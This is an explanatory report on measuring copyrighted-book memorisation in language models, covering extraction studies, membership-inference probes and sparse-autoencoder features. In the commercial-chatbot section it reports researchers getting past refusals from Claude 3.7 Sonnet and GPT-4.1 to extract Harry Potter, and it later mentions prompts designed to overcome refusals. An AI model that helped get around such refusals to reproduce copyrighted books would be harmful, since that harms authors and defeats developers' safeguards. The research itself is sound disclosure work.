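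*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* applied the probabilistic test to 200 books from Books3 and 14 open-weight models. The researchers picked 100 of the books at random and chose the others deliberately, including popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta. They moved a 100-token window through each book 10 characters at a time, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. A passage counted as extracted if the model would produce its suffix with a probability of at least 0.1%. Coverage is the share of the book's characters that fall inside at least one extracted suffix.

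Most of the models had memorized little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized the most, and even its coverage of most books was below 2%, but its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96%. The next table compares that book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. Its columns use stricter thresholds than 0.1%. All three models were trained on Books3.

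| Model | Book | Coverage at p ≥ 1% | At p ≥ 10% | At p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

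An average over many books hides this variation. When the researchers drew random passages from the whole of Books3, they extracted only about 0.6% of them from Llama 3.1 70B. A defendant could accurately cite that figure to argue that memorization is rare, even though the same model has memorized practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. A plaintiff whose book was memorized as little as *Sandman Slim* cannot rely on the *Harry Potter* result. Most books by the authors suing Meta showed very little memorization, although Llama 3.1 70B had memorized much of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*.

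How much text can be extracted depends as much on the model as on the book. Coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was 49% for Llama 3.1 70B but only about 4% and 6% for models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Newer Llama models generally memorized more than older ones of the same size, even though Meta trained all of them on Books3, so a result for one version is poor evidence of how much the next has memorized.

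Two negative controls support the 0.1% threshold. The researchers ran the procedure on novels published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training data ended. In one of these novels, no passage except the copyright notice and some popular quotations had a probability as high as 10⁻¹⁵, a trillionth of the threshold. They also ran the procedure on Coates's book with Phi 4, a Microsoft model not trained on whole copyrighted books. Phi 4 completed only four short stretches, all famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and from a speech by Barack Obama. So a passage that passes the threshold is very probably memorized, but the model may have learned it from a source other than the book under test.

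Extracting a book in 50-token pieces requires already having the book, since half of each window goes into the prompt. The researchers therefore also tried to extract *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B in one continuous run, starting with only "Mr. and Mrs. D". They used beam search, a decoding rule that follows several candidate continuations at once and keeps the most probable. The model generated 50 tokens at a time, and each new prompt contained about the last 3,000 tokens of the text. After the first few pages, the prompts contained only the model's own output, apart from chapter headings that the software inserted where the model would otherwise have stopped. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page novel, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Most of the differences were in formatting and spelling.

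A passage with a probability of 0.1% takes about 1,000 tries on average to extract if the software samples tokens according to the model's probabilities, but beam search can sometimes find it, or a near copy, on the first try. How hard a text is to extract therefore depends partly on the decoding rule, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model can choose.

Lemley and Cooper describe the same experiment with the opening of *Sandman Slim*. The model produced fluent first-person prose that soon departed from the novel, but it named the narrator, James Stark, whom the prompt had not mentioned. The model had evidently learned something about the book, perhaps from reviews, without storing enough of the wording to reproduce it.

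### Commercial chatbots

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial systems between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They gave each one the first sentence or so of a book and asked it to continue word for word. If the answer roughly matched the book, they kept asking for more without supplying any further text from it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied at once, but the researchers first had to get past refusals from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

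Because they could not see token probabilities, they relied on long matches. Their software joined matching runs separated by no more than two words and dropped those shorter than 20 words. It then joined neighboring runs across gaps of up to 10 words and dropped anything shorter than 100 words. The score was the remaining text as a share of the book. This method misses text that the chatbot produces out of order, so it probably understates extraction. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were as follows.

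| System | Share of book extracted | Longest near-exact run | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 31 | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each system in the table and mostly reported the best run, and they warn that the results do not show which model memorized most. GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. The researchers recovered more text when they restarted at the beginning of each chapter and kept trying after refusals, so the 4% figure partly reflects the procedure.

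*Harry Potter* was again an exception. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced nearly all of *1984* and of two novels that are out of copyright, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, but most runs on the 11 copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. A small percentage can still be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 reproduced came to about 3,700 words. GPT-4.1 retold details of the same novel's opening scene, such as the pale shape among the trees and the doomed knight, but produced no matching passage long enough to count as extraction. Whether such retelling infringes copyright is a separate question.

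As a negative control, the researchers tried a novel published at the end of July 2025, after training had ended for all four systems, and none of the systems got past the first step. All four also failed on *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance that is in Books3. A failure at the first step therefore does not show whether the developer left a book out of the training data or the model was trained on it but did not retain it.

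The researchers told the four companies about their results in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic's chat interface no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet by the end of November. The procedure still worked on some of the systems at the end of the 90 days. A rights holder who finds such an output has good reason to record it immediately, with the date, prompts and model version, because the company may soon be running a different system.

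### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) further trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose. They then gave the models summaries of excerpts from other books. According to the paper, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, with unbroken runs of more than 460 words. Training on Haruki Murakami's novels alone brought out text by more than 30 other authors. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well in a test on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Since the further training did not include the test books, the researchers conclude that it reopened access to text the models had stored earlier.

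The 460 words are a single run of text, whereas the 85–90% combines matches from many separate outputs. To get that percentage, the researchers cut each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words, had GPT-4o summarize each excerpt at about half its length, and generated 100 continuations from every summary. They counted a word of the book as covered if it fell within a run of five or more words that also appeared in any continuation, including those generated from other excerpts. For each book, the generated text they searched was about 100 times as long as the book itself.

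In a published critique of this measure, Cooper accepts that the long runs are real extraction and thinks it plausible that further training can reveal a great deal of memorized text. But Cooper argues that the coverage figure cannot show how much. A five-word run such as "two cups on the table" may match by chance. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the paper reported coverage of 20–51% even though no continuation matched its own excerpt for more than 20 words in a row.

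The summaries are a second source of false matches. They give the characters and events in the original order, and sometimes use the original phrases. Liu and colleagues removed any five-word run that also appeared in the prompt, but a model can still assemble a match from scattered words. In Cooper's invented example, the summary mentions a hobbit named Frodo who, with his companion Sam, decides to go down to the marsh. A model that writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" scores eight matching words, which it could do without having been trained on the book.

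A negative control would show how much these effects matter. Cooper proposes running the whole procedure, including the summaries, on books published after the models were trained. The paper's closest experiment to this replaced the novels used for further training with machine-made stories. After that training, GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* roughly tripled, from 6.3% to 19.4%, but the longest single run it recited stayed at 18 words. Liu and colleagues emphasize that training on real novels produced far more coverage than training on machine-made stories, and infer that earlier exposure to the books drives the result. Cooper replies that training on literary prose may simply make a model better at turning a detailed summary into book-like wording.

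Another version of the paper contains analyses that Cooper does not discuss and that help settle parts of the dispute. One groups the covered words by the length of the longest match containing each word. When the model was trained on one author and tested on others, coverage averaged 48.5%, but 76.6% of the covered words lay in matches of only five to nine words. Only 5.6% lay in matches of 50 words or more, which amounts to roughly 3% of a typical book. When the training and test books were by the same author, the corresponding figure was well under 1%. Cooper was therefore right that short matches make up most of the headline number. For a few books, though, long matches covered far more of the text than predictable phrasing or text leaked through the summaries could plausibly explain. In GPT-4o's output, runs of at least 50 words covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 43.6% of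 both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*.

In the same version, Liu and colleagues also estimated how much coverage arises by chance. They compared each of 30 books with text that the models had generated for unrelated books, and found average coverage of 11.1%. Coverage in the real tests of those 30 books averaged 35.2%, so chance matches could account for nearly a third of it. This estimate probably understates the false matches, because a summary of an unrelated book does not supply the names and events of the book under test. In a third analysis, they found almost no correlation between a summary's word overlap with its excerpt and the length of the longest match. Leakage is therefore an unlikely explanation for the long runs. The analysis provides little evidence about the short ones, because it used only the longest match for each excerpt and every prompt contained a detailed summary.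 The control that Cooper asked for, with books that the models cannot have seen, would address both problems.

Liu and colleagues also suggest that such output could substitute for buying the book. Cooper objects that the covered words are scattered among other text, and that both putting them in order and writing the summaries require the original. Cooper estimates that generating the text with GPT-4o costs about $11,500 for 81 books, or about $140 each. These points concern the harm to an author's sales, not whether the models store the text. To prove storage, an expert would do better to cite the 50-word runs for the book in the case than the coverage figure.

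### Matches without memorization

Almost any method can look successful when tested only on famous texts. One published method searches for a prompt that makes the model output a chosen sentence, which counts as memorized if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. Cooper and colleagues used this method to get Llama 2 13B to produce a well-known line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The same search made the model produce a sentence of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson spoke in 2026, long after the model was trained. The search therefore could not show that the model had memorized Gretzky's line, although the model may well have done so.

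Cooper and colleagues cite a more basic objection, made in 2025 papers by Liu and others (a different paper from *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*) and by Morris and others. These papers argue that extraction is unreliable evidence because models can also produce text that did not appear word for word in their training data. This can happen, for example, when the text is easy to predict, like a list of the American states in alphabetical order, or when the training data contained a slightly different version, such as one with other punctuation.

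Cooper and colleagues answer the first point with calibration and the second by definition. They count a passage as part of the training data if the data contained a near-duplicate of it, and as a non-member only if the data contained nothing sufficiently close. This definition is sensible for a claim about what the model stores, since a changed comma makes no difference to the author's wording, but it does not help a plaintiff prove where the developer got the text. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, by Liu and colleagues, shows how uncertain inferences about the source can be. They searched two large collections of web text for the longest runs they had extracted, and found no exact match for about 90% of those over 150 words. They took this as a sign that the developers had used complete pirated books. But when they ignored capitalization and punctuation, only about 13% of these runs were missing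 from the web text. Most of the passages had therefore been available on the open web in some form, although the remaining 13%, and the presence of 80 of the 81 books in known pirate collections, still give the inference some support.

For calibration, Cooper and colleagues compare each passage with *N* control passages that the model cannot have seen. The controls must match it in source, format and length, and the tester must use exactly the same procedure on all of them. The p-value is

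(1 + the number of controls that score at least as high as the passage) / (N + 1).

The formula works like the ranking test for canaries, but with a weaker guarantee that the comparison is fair. A canary's owner ensures fairness by drawing the string at random, whereas here the tester has to find comparable controls. Controls from a technical manual would make almost any novel or list look unusual, even if the model had never trained on it.

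The false positive rate also applies to each passage separately. At a rate of 1%, testing all 27,000 passages in *The Great Gatsby* would flag about 270 even if the model had memorized nothing. For a single book, Cooper and colleagues therefore use a whole unseen book as the control, as they did for *The Da Vinci Code*. Across the books they tested with Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds for a 50-token suffix ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, a millionfold spread. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of comparison book, and an opposing expert could reasonably ask for several.

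### Memorization without matches

An expert who tests a model only with short prompts can miss most of the text it has stored. With 50-token prefixes, coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B was about 12.5%, but with 800-token prefixes it rose to nearly 80%. Coverage of a novel the model had not seen stayed at zero, apart from the copyright notice, so the longer prompts did not simply make any prose predictable.

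A single query can also miss memorized text because a model's answers to the same prompt vary. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Copyright Detective*, asked several models 1,000 times each for the first 300 words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. They scored each answer by the longest sequence of words it shared with the book in the same order, allowing gaps. The scores of one version of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, ranged from 0 to a perfect 1, so a single query could have suggested either no memorization or complete memorization. GPT-4o mini never scored above about 0.1, and the researchers describe it as genuinely safe. But in their next experiment, with prompts designed to overcome refusals, many of its answers scored around 0.7 on the opening of *The Hobbit*. The books differ, and a score that allows gaps is weaker evidence than a long exact match. Still, repeating a request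 that a model has learned to refuse, even 1,000 times, does not reveal what is in its weights.

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B both before and after training it as a chatbot, which allows a more direct comparison. When Liu and colleagues tested both versions, the earlier one reached coverage of up to 92% on their measure, with a run of 2,680 words. In the chatbot version, coverage of the same books fell to between 10.5% and 24.5%, which is not far above what chance matches might produce. After further training on Murakami's novels, it rose again to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The percentages share the weakness of the five-word measure, but the 2,680-word run does not. The chatbot training had suppressed much of the recitation without removing the text from the weights, so a plaintiff who could only question the chatbot would have seen little sign of the text.

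## Reading membership from a model's internal states

The tests described so far use only a model's probabilities or the text it produces. A party with the weights can also examine the activations. Chatbot training can suppress recitation without removing text from the weights, so the activations might also contain traces of training that do not appear in the outputs. The usual tool for finding them is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict one property from the activations, in this case membership.

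### How a probe works

The tester starts with some texts known to be members and others known to be non-members, and runs each through the model. At a given layer, the tester condenses the activations into one list of numbers, *h*, by keeping those for the last token or by averaging over all tokens. The probe then computes

P(member | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The term w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total, w · h + *b*, into a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5 and a total of 2 gives about 0.88. Logistic regression, a standard method, finds the *w* and *b* that make the known labels most probable. The tester fits a separate probe at every layer and uses another set of labeled texts to choose the best probe. To score a disputed book, the tester runs its text through the model,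 applies the formula at the chosen layer, and compares the result with a threshold set on known non-members.

A book's score depends on the mix of labeled texts, usually half members and half non-members, and on how closely the book resembles them. A score of 88% therefore does not mean there is an 88% chance that the developer used the book.

A probe can also overfit its examples. With 4,000 activations per text and only 200 labeled texts, it can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Only its accuracy on texts that weren't used to train the probe is evidence that it can detect membership.

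### Making members to order

Labels are hard to get because an outsider does not know what the developer trained on. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, solved this by creating their own members. They collected 100 or 200 texts that the model could not have seen because they were too recent or ChatGPT had just written them. They labeled a random half as members and trained the model further on that half, in two passes. They fitted the probe to the activations of this altered copy, then applied it to the original model's activations on the texts they wanted to classify.

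On WikiMIA, a set of old and new Wikipedia pages, the probe had an AUROC of 0.70 for Pythia 2.8B and 0.68 for OPT 6.7B, compared with 0.64 and 0.63 for the plain loss. The researchers also built ArxivMIA, a harder set of scientific paper abstracts. On that set, the probe had an AUROC of 0.59 for TinyLLaMA 1.1B and 0.60 for OpenLLaMA 13B, compared with 0.45 and 0.49 for the loss. The probe beat the best competing test by two to five percentage points. At a false positive rate of 5%, it identified only 7–9% of the members in ArxivMIA. If a developer had used a tenth of the candidate abstracts, at most about 16% of those flagged would be members.

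Both benchmarks separate members from non-members by date, so a classifier can score above chance on them without access to the model. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, trained such a blind baseline on word counts alone and got an AUROC of 0.99 on WikiMIA and 0.60 on ArxivMIA. The probe did much worse than this baseline on WikiMIA and no better on ArxivMIA. It could not have learned to recognize dates from its training labels, because Liu and colleagues assigned those at random among new texts. But what it did learn may still correlate with date, and these benchmarks cannot show whether it detects membership or date.

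Another result suggests that the groups in ArxivMIA differ in more than membership. On the computer science abstracts, the compression-corrected loss had an AUROC of 0.38 for TinyLLaMA, so it usually rated the new abstracts as more likely to be training data than the actual training abstracts. Reversing the score would have given an AUROC of 0.62, close to the probe's 0.64.

The fairest test in the study used a model Oren and colleagues deliberately trained on two sets of exam questions. The probe's AUROC was 0.54 for questions the model was trained on once and 0.52 for those it was trained on twice. The other tests did slightly worse. Probes also transferred poorly between kinds of text. A probe fitted to Wikipedia pages scored 0.52 on the abstracts, while one fitted to abstracts scored 0.57. A novelist's expert would therefore probably need labeled novels to fit a probe.

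### The choice of non-members

Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2024), in *LUMIA*, object that the altered copy may not behave like the original model. The objection is fair, since training twice on a few dozen texts is quite unlike training on them once among trillions of tokens. They instead fitted probes directly to benchmarks, using 80% of the labeled texts for training and 20% for testing. They averaged the activations over all tokens and fitted a probe at each layer of the Pythia and GPT-Neo models, whose training data is public. The probes were small neural networks, despite the "linear" in the paper's subtitle. They report an average improvement in AUROC of about 16% over earlier methods.

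The AUROC depended heavily on the choice of non-members. The table compares their probes with the word classifier. All rows except the first use the 12-billion-weight Pythia model and the Pile, a public collection randomly split into training and test data. The benchmark's light filtering removed only near-copies of training data from the test set, while its heavy filtering removed any test text that shared more than 20% of its seven-token runs with the training data.

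| Texts | Choice of non-members | Probe of Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues | Word classifier of Meeus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Later date | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Web pages | Random, light filtering | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Biomedical papers | Random, light filtering | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Biomedical papers | Random, heavy filtering | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Computer code | Random, light filtering | 0.77 | 0.68 |
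| Computer code | Random, heavy filtering | 0.93 | 0.86 |

For biomedical papers, the AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.98 for the same model. Heavy filtering leaves only unusual non-members, which are easy to recognize from their vocabulary alone.

The probe beat the word classifier in most rows, but that does not prove it detected membership. Activations carry far more information about topic, period and style than word counts do, so a probe can also be better at separating texts by those features. On WikiMIA, a probe of the smallest GPT-Neo model already reached 0.90, although a model with only 125 million weights memorizes little. In the Pythia models, layers 3 to 5 were enough for good results on the benchmarks split by date, and early layers tend to reflect wording. Both results suggest that the probe was detecting when the texts were written. A tester could check this by fitting the same probe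 to a model trained on neither group of texts. If the probe separated the groups equally well there, it could not be detecting membership.

The lightly filtered Pile texts are the best evidence for probes. Excluding computer code, where even the word classifier did well, the probes of the large Pythia model scored between 0.57 and 0.60, compared with 0.49 to 0.53 for the plain loss. However, comparing the loss with a reference model's, which requires no activations, gave scores between 0.51 and 0.58. Part of the remaining advantage may also be luck. Each test set had about 200 members and 200 non-members, so a useless probe would typically score within 0.03 of 0.5 in a single run. The researchers also reported the best result from the model's 36 layers.

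Later methods use other internal signals. Tang, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *Identifying Pre-training Data in LLMs*, look for "member neurons", units that are at least 1.5 times as often active on 100 known training texts as on 100 other texts. They avoided the date problem by taking all their news articles from August 2017, and report an AUROC of 0.997 for OPT 6.7B, compared with 0.718 for the best earlier method. But they created non-members by using software to translate articles into French and back, replace some of the words, or rewrite the text, so the neurons may be responding to machine-altered prose rather than to membership. *AttenMIA* (2026) uses attention, the measure of how strongly each token draws on the others, and *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) uses gradients, the changes that training on a text would make to the weights. Both still train a classifier on labeled examples.

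### A probe with controls

In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared each probe with a blind baseline built from word frequencies and surface statistics. They also shuffled the membership labels and refitted the probe. A probe fitted to random labels should score 0.5 on new texts, so a higher score would point to a fault in the procedure, such as excerpts of one document appearing in both the training and test texts. They counted a probe as informative only if it beat the blind baseline and the version fitted to shuffled labels scored near 0.5.

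Their best result was an AUROC of 0.78, around layer 20 of the 28-layer model Qwen2-7B, well above the blind baseline. The texts came from a benchmark built from Wikipedia summaries in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025). The presumed members are versions from the end of 2016, and the non-members are versions of the same summaries edited in 2024 or later. This keeps the topics the same but leaves at least seven years of edits between the two groups. Shuffling the labels does not test for that difference, and a word count may miss changes that a language model detects. The 2016 versions are also only presumed members, because Qwen2 came out in 2024 and Alibaba may have trained it on versions from between those years.

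On the same benchmark, Dai and colleagues cite an AUROC of only 0.506 for Min-K%++, a refinement of the Min-K% score. Either the activations contain a strong membership signal that barely affects the model's token probabilities, or the probe mostly detects the age of the text.

Their next result makes the second explanation more likely. Tulu 3 is an open model whose makers published the data they used to turn it into a chatbot. The researchers tested probes on two parts of that data, using examples left out of the training mix as non-members. The AUROC peaked at 0.553 on Aya, a multilingual collection of instructions, and at 0.605 on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Without the date split, most of the effect disappeared. The comparison is imperfect because the model and the stage of training also differ.

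In an appendix, the researchers tested probes on a model whose training data they controlled. They trained Tulu 2 7B on randomly chosen competition mathematics problems, so they knew which problems it had seen. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.30 to 0.55 across layers, no clear improvement over the model before this training, while a loss-based test reached 0.61. The probes did worse than the loss-based test in this controlled setting, but the evidence is weak because each draw had only 32 members and 32 non-members.

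### Information that a model holds and information that it uses

Because the yes-or-no probe was so insensitive, Dai and colleagues also measured how well each layer predicts the next token of a text. They start from a null loss, the loss of a guesser that knows only how common each token is. They then define two scores for each layer ℓ, averaged over the tokens of the text:

D(ℓ) = average of [L_null − L_probe(ℓ)]

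U(ℓ) = average of [L_null − L_lens(ℓ)]

L_probe is the loss of a new linear classifier trained to predict the next token from that layer's activations. L_lens is the loss when the researchers apply the model's own output step directly to that layer, skipping the later layers. *D* therefore measures how much information the classifier can decode from the layer, and *U* measures how much the model's output step can already use. If the null loss is 5.0, the classifier's loss 3.0 and the lens loss 4.2, then *D* is 2.0 and *U* is 0.8. The remaining 1.2 is information in the activations that the output step cannot yet use.

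Training on one text also changes how a model handles similar texts, so the researchers compared how much each score changed for members and for non-members:

membership effect = average change for members − average change for non-members.

Ordinary further training on the texts raised both scores more for members than for non-members, and the effect grew with more passes. The team then examined ADRA, an attack that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to encourage a model to reconstruct candidate texts. It is based on the idea that a model can more easily reconstruct texts it was trained on. The attack lowered *U* for every text, but less for members. With the stronger version, ADRA+, this left members ahead by 0.18 to 0.20 at the final layer, equivalent to about a 20% higher probability for a typical correct token. The effect on *D* was negligible, so the attack changed how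 the model used what it had stored rather than the amount stored. Activation patching showed that the effect was mainly in the middle layers.

This suggests that a tester with the weights can train the model further to bring out a signal, as well as read its activations. Simpler interventions achieved less. For the model with ordinary further training, the researchers added the average difference between members and non-members to the activations at several layers, which raised the AUROC only to 0.60.

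They also found a kind of training that the loss does not detect. Developers often improve a model's mathematics by rewarding it for correct final answers, without training it on the written solutions. The researchers trained Qwen2-7B this way on 640 problems, including the 64 members under test, and held out another 64. The AUROC of the loss stayed at 0.49 after two passes, whereas ordinary training on the members' written solutions raised it to 0.66 after one pass and 0.91 after two. The membership effects on *D* and *U* were also close to zero after the reward-based training. Yet the model's accuracy rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the problems used in training and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on the others, a barely statistically significant difference. A publisher of exam questions cannot therefore treat a negative result from the loss as evidence that a developer did not train on the questions.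 The problem is smaller for novels and news articles, which developers normally use for ordinary next-token training.

### Whether access to the weights gives better proof

On this evidence, probes sometimes detect membership slightly better than the plain loss does, but they do not provide better proof. A probe needs labeled examples, and a plaintiff who has a reliable list of members has usually seen the training corpus and can search it for the book. A probe fitted to documented members might still be useful if the developer had deleted the corpus but kept the weights and some records of what the corpus contained.

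The model's weights also don't provide a comparison model trained without the disputed book, so the false positive rate for that book remains unknown. A probe is more vulnerable than the loss in one respect, because the formula for the loss is fixed in advance, while a probe learns its weights from the labeled examples and can pick up any difference between the two groups. If the known members are older thrillers and the known non-members are newer ones, the probe may flag any older thriller, whether or not the developer trained on it, and the measured error rate would not reveal the problem.

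An expert who uses a probe also has many choices to make, including which prompt and layer to use. Liu and colleagues raised the AUROC for TinyLLaMA from 0.54 to 0.59 by placing each abstract inside a question about whether it was correct. Such tuning is legitimate if the final test uses other texts, but an opposing expert would want to know how many prompts and layers the tester tried.

An AUROC near 0.6 says little about a single book. If the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, a test with an AUROC of 0.6 catches about 2.5% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. With a tenth of candidates used, a flagged book would be a member with probability

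0.1 × 0.025 / (0.1 × 0.025 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 22%.

Under the same assumptions, even the 0.78 from the Wikipedia benchmark gives only about 55%, and that holds only if the probe was detecting membership at all.

A book offers many passages to test, whereas most published tests use short texts. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) notes that many stop at 128 or 256 tokens. If a probe's errors on different passages were independent, averaging its scores over 100 passages would raise the AUROC from 0.6 to 0.99. But the passages of a book share an author, a period and a subject, so a probe that mistakes one for training data will tend to mistake the others too. When Meeus and colleagues applied two tests based on token probabilities to whole scientific papers from the Pile's random split, neither did much better than guessing.

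### An experiment that would answer the objections

The best remedy is to randomize which works go into the training data. Before training, the developer or a research group would collect several thousand comparable books and toss a coin for each to decide whether to include it. Date, topic and style would then differ between the groups only by chance. After training, the researchers would fit the probe to some of the books, fix the layer and threshold, and test it on other books, preferably by different authors. They would also run a reference-model test on the same test books to see whether the activations add information, and report how many members each method identifies at a false positive rate of 1%.

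Researchers could add a probe to the existing experiment by Banaei and colleagues, in which a random draw decided which document of each matched pair the model was trained on. Developers have also published random training and test splits for models such as Pythia and OLMo. The word classifier of Meeus and colleagues scored between 0.48 and 0.55 on the Pile's split before any filtering, about what one would expect if the training and test documents do not differ.

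Randomly dividing texts into members and non-members does not prevent overlap between the two sets. In the Pile's Wikipedia articles, an average of 32.5% of seven-token sequences in the non-members also occur in the training data, so the model was trained on parts of many supposedly unseen texts. Heavy filtering removes the overlap but brings back the differences between the sets that randomization was meant to eliminate. Researchers would do better to group editions, excerpts and close copies first, then randomly assign each group as a whole.

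They should also compare the probe with the blind baseline at a low false positive rate, as well as by AUROC. Das and colleagues examined an image-caption dataset whose creators had made members and non-members hard to tell apart on average. A blind baseline that looked for telltale words and characters still identified 8.9% of the members at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 2.5% for the best published attack.

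The resulting error rate would apply only to one model and one kind of work. Activations are arranged differently in separately trained models, so a probe fitted to OLMo cannot simply be applied to a commercial model. Fitting a new probe would require texts labeled by whether the commercial model was trained on them. A developer could create these labels by holding out a random share of works from every training run and recording which ones.

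## Finding features that respond to a work, an author or a person

Feature analysis, unlike a probe, doesn't require texts already known to be in or out of the training data. It breaks a model's activations into thousands of components, called features, many of which respond to something recognizable, such as a city, a legal phrase or a character in a novel. A litigant could search for a feature that responds to a particular book or person, and argue that the model must have learned it from the disputed material.

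### How a sparse autoencoder works

The individual numbers in a model's activations are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features, drawn from a large learned set. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the standard form. For the list of activations *x* at one token and one layer, an encoder computes how active each feature is, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from the features:

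f(x) = g(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The matrices W and constants b are learned in training, and g sets negative or small values to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction in activation space. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical small setup, in which each list has 512 numbers and the autoencoder has 8,192 features, of which at most 64 can be active at once.

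Training minimizes a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x)).

The first part is the error in the rebuilt activations. S is the sparsity penalty, for example the number of active features, and λ sets its weight. If λ is 0.02, a solution with 100 active features and an error of 2.0 has a loss of 4.0, while one with 40 active features and an error of 2.6 has a loss of 3.4, so training moves toward the second. A popular variant called TopK has no penalty and keeps only the k most active features.

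This process produces features without labels. To label a feature, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature is most active, and look for what they have in common. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, for example, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) searched two million tokens and kept 15 short excerpts per feature. Usually a language model then writes the label, and researchers test whether a language model can use it to predict where the feature is active in other text.

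An autoencoder is also more likely to learn a feature for the disputed novel if the expert includes many copies of the novel in its training text, even if the model under study never trained on the book. The expert should therefore use a published autoencoder, or at least disclose the text used to train a new one.

### Features for familiar names

The features closest to what a litigant wants respond to whether a model knows a person or thing. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models about thousands of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong. They then scored every feature at the last token of the name:

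separation = share of known entities on which it fires − share of unknown entities on which it fires.

They picked the feature whose lowest score across the four categories was highest, so that it would work for all of them. In the smaller model, this feature fires on "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*. A second feature, chosen the same way for unknown entities, fires on "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men*.

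These features also affect the model's behavior. When the researchers added the "unknown" feature's direction to the activations of the smaller model's chatbot version, the chatbot refused to answer almost every question, even one about a famous player. Adding the "known" direction made it invent facts about a player who does not exist.

However, the researchers defined "known" by the model's answers rather than by its training data. They classed the basketball player Leo Barnhorst as unknown to the smaller model, which gave his birthplace as Berlin. Since he has a Wikidata entry, the training data may well have mentioned him. If the "known" feature does not activate on a name, that is weak evidence that the developer never used text about the person.

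The feature also gives false positives. Ferrando and colleagues tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the "known" feature still fired on 6% of the titles in the smaller Gemma model, 22% in the larger one and 13.4% in Llama 3.1 8B. Some titles may have appeared in older text with another meaning, so the rate for entirely new names could be lower. They also checked whether the features merely track how predictable a name's tokens are, and found correlations of no more than 0.07.

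Later work suggests that the spelling of a name accounts for part of the signal. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) measures how widely activations are spread in a family of Polish language models. The measure separated familiar names from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of 0.94–0.98, but it also separated unfamiliar real names from invented ones at 0.70–0.82. If it reflected familiarity alone, the second score should have been about 0.5. By the strictest standard, the smallest model answered none of 42 questions about the familiar entities correctly, even though its activations distinguished them from the rest. This matters to private individuals because a model's activations may distinguish a person's name as familiar even when the model cannot state any fact about that person.

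### Features that reduce copying

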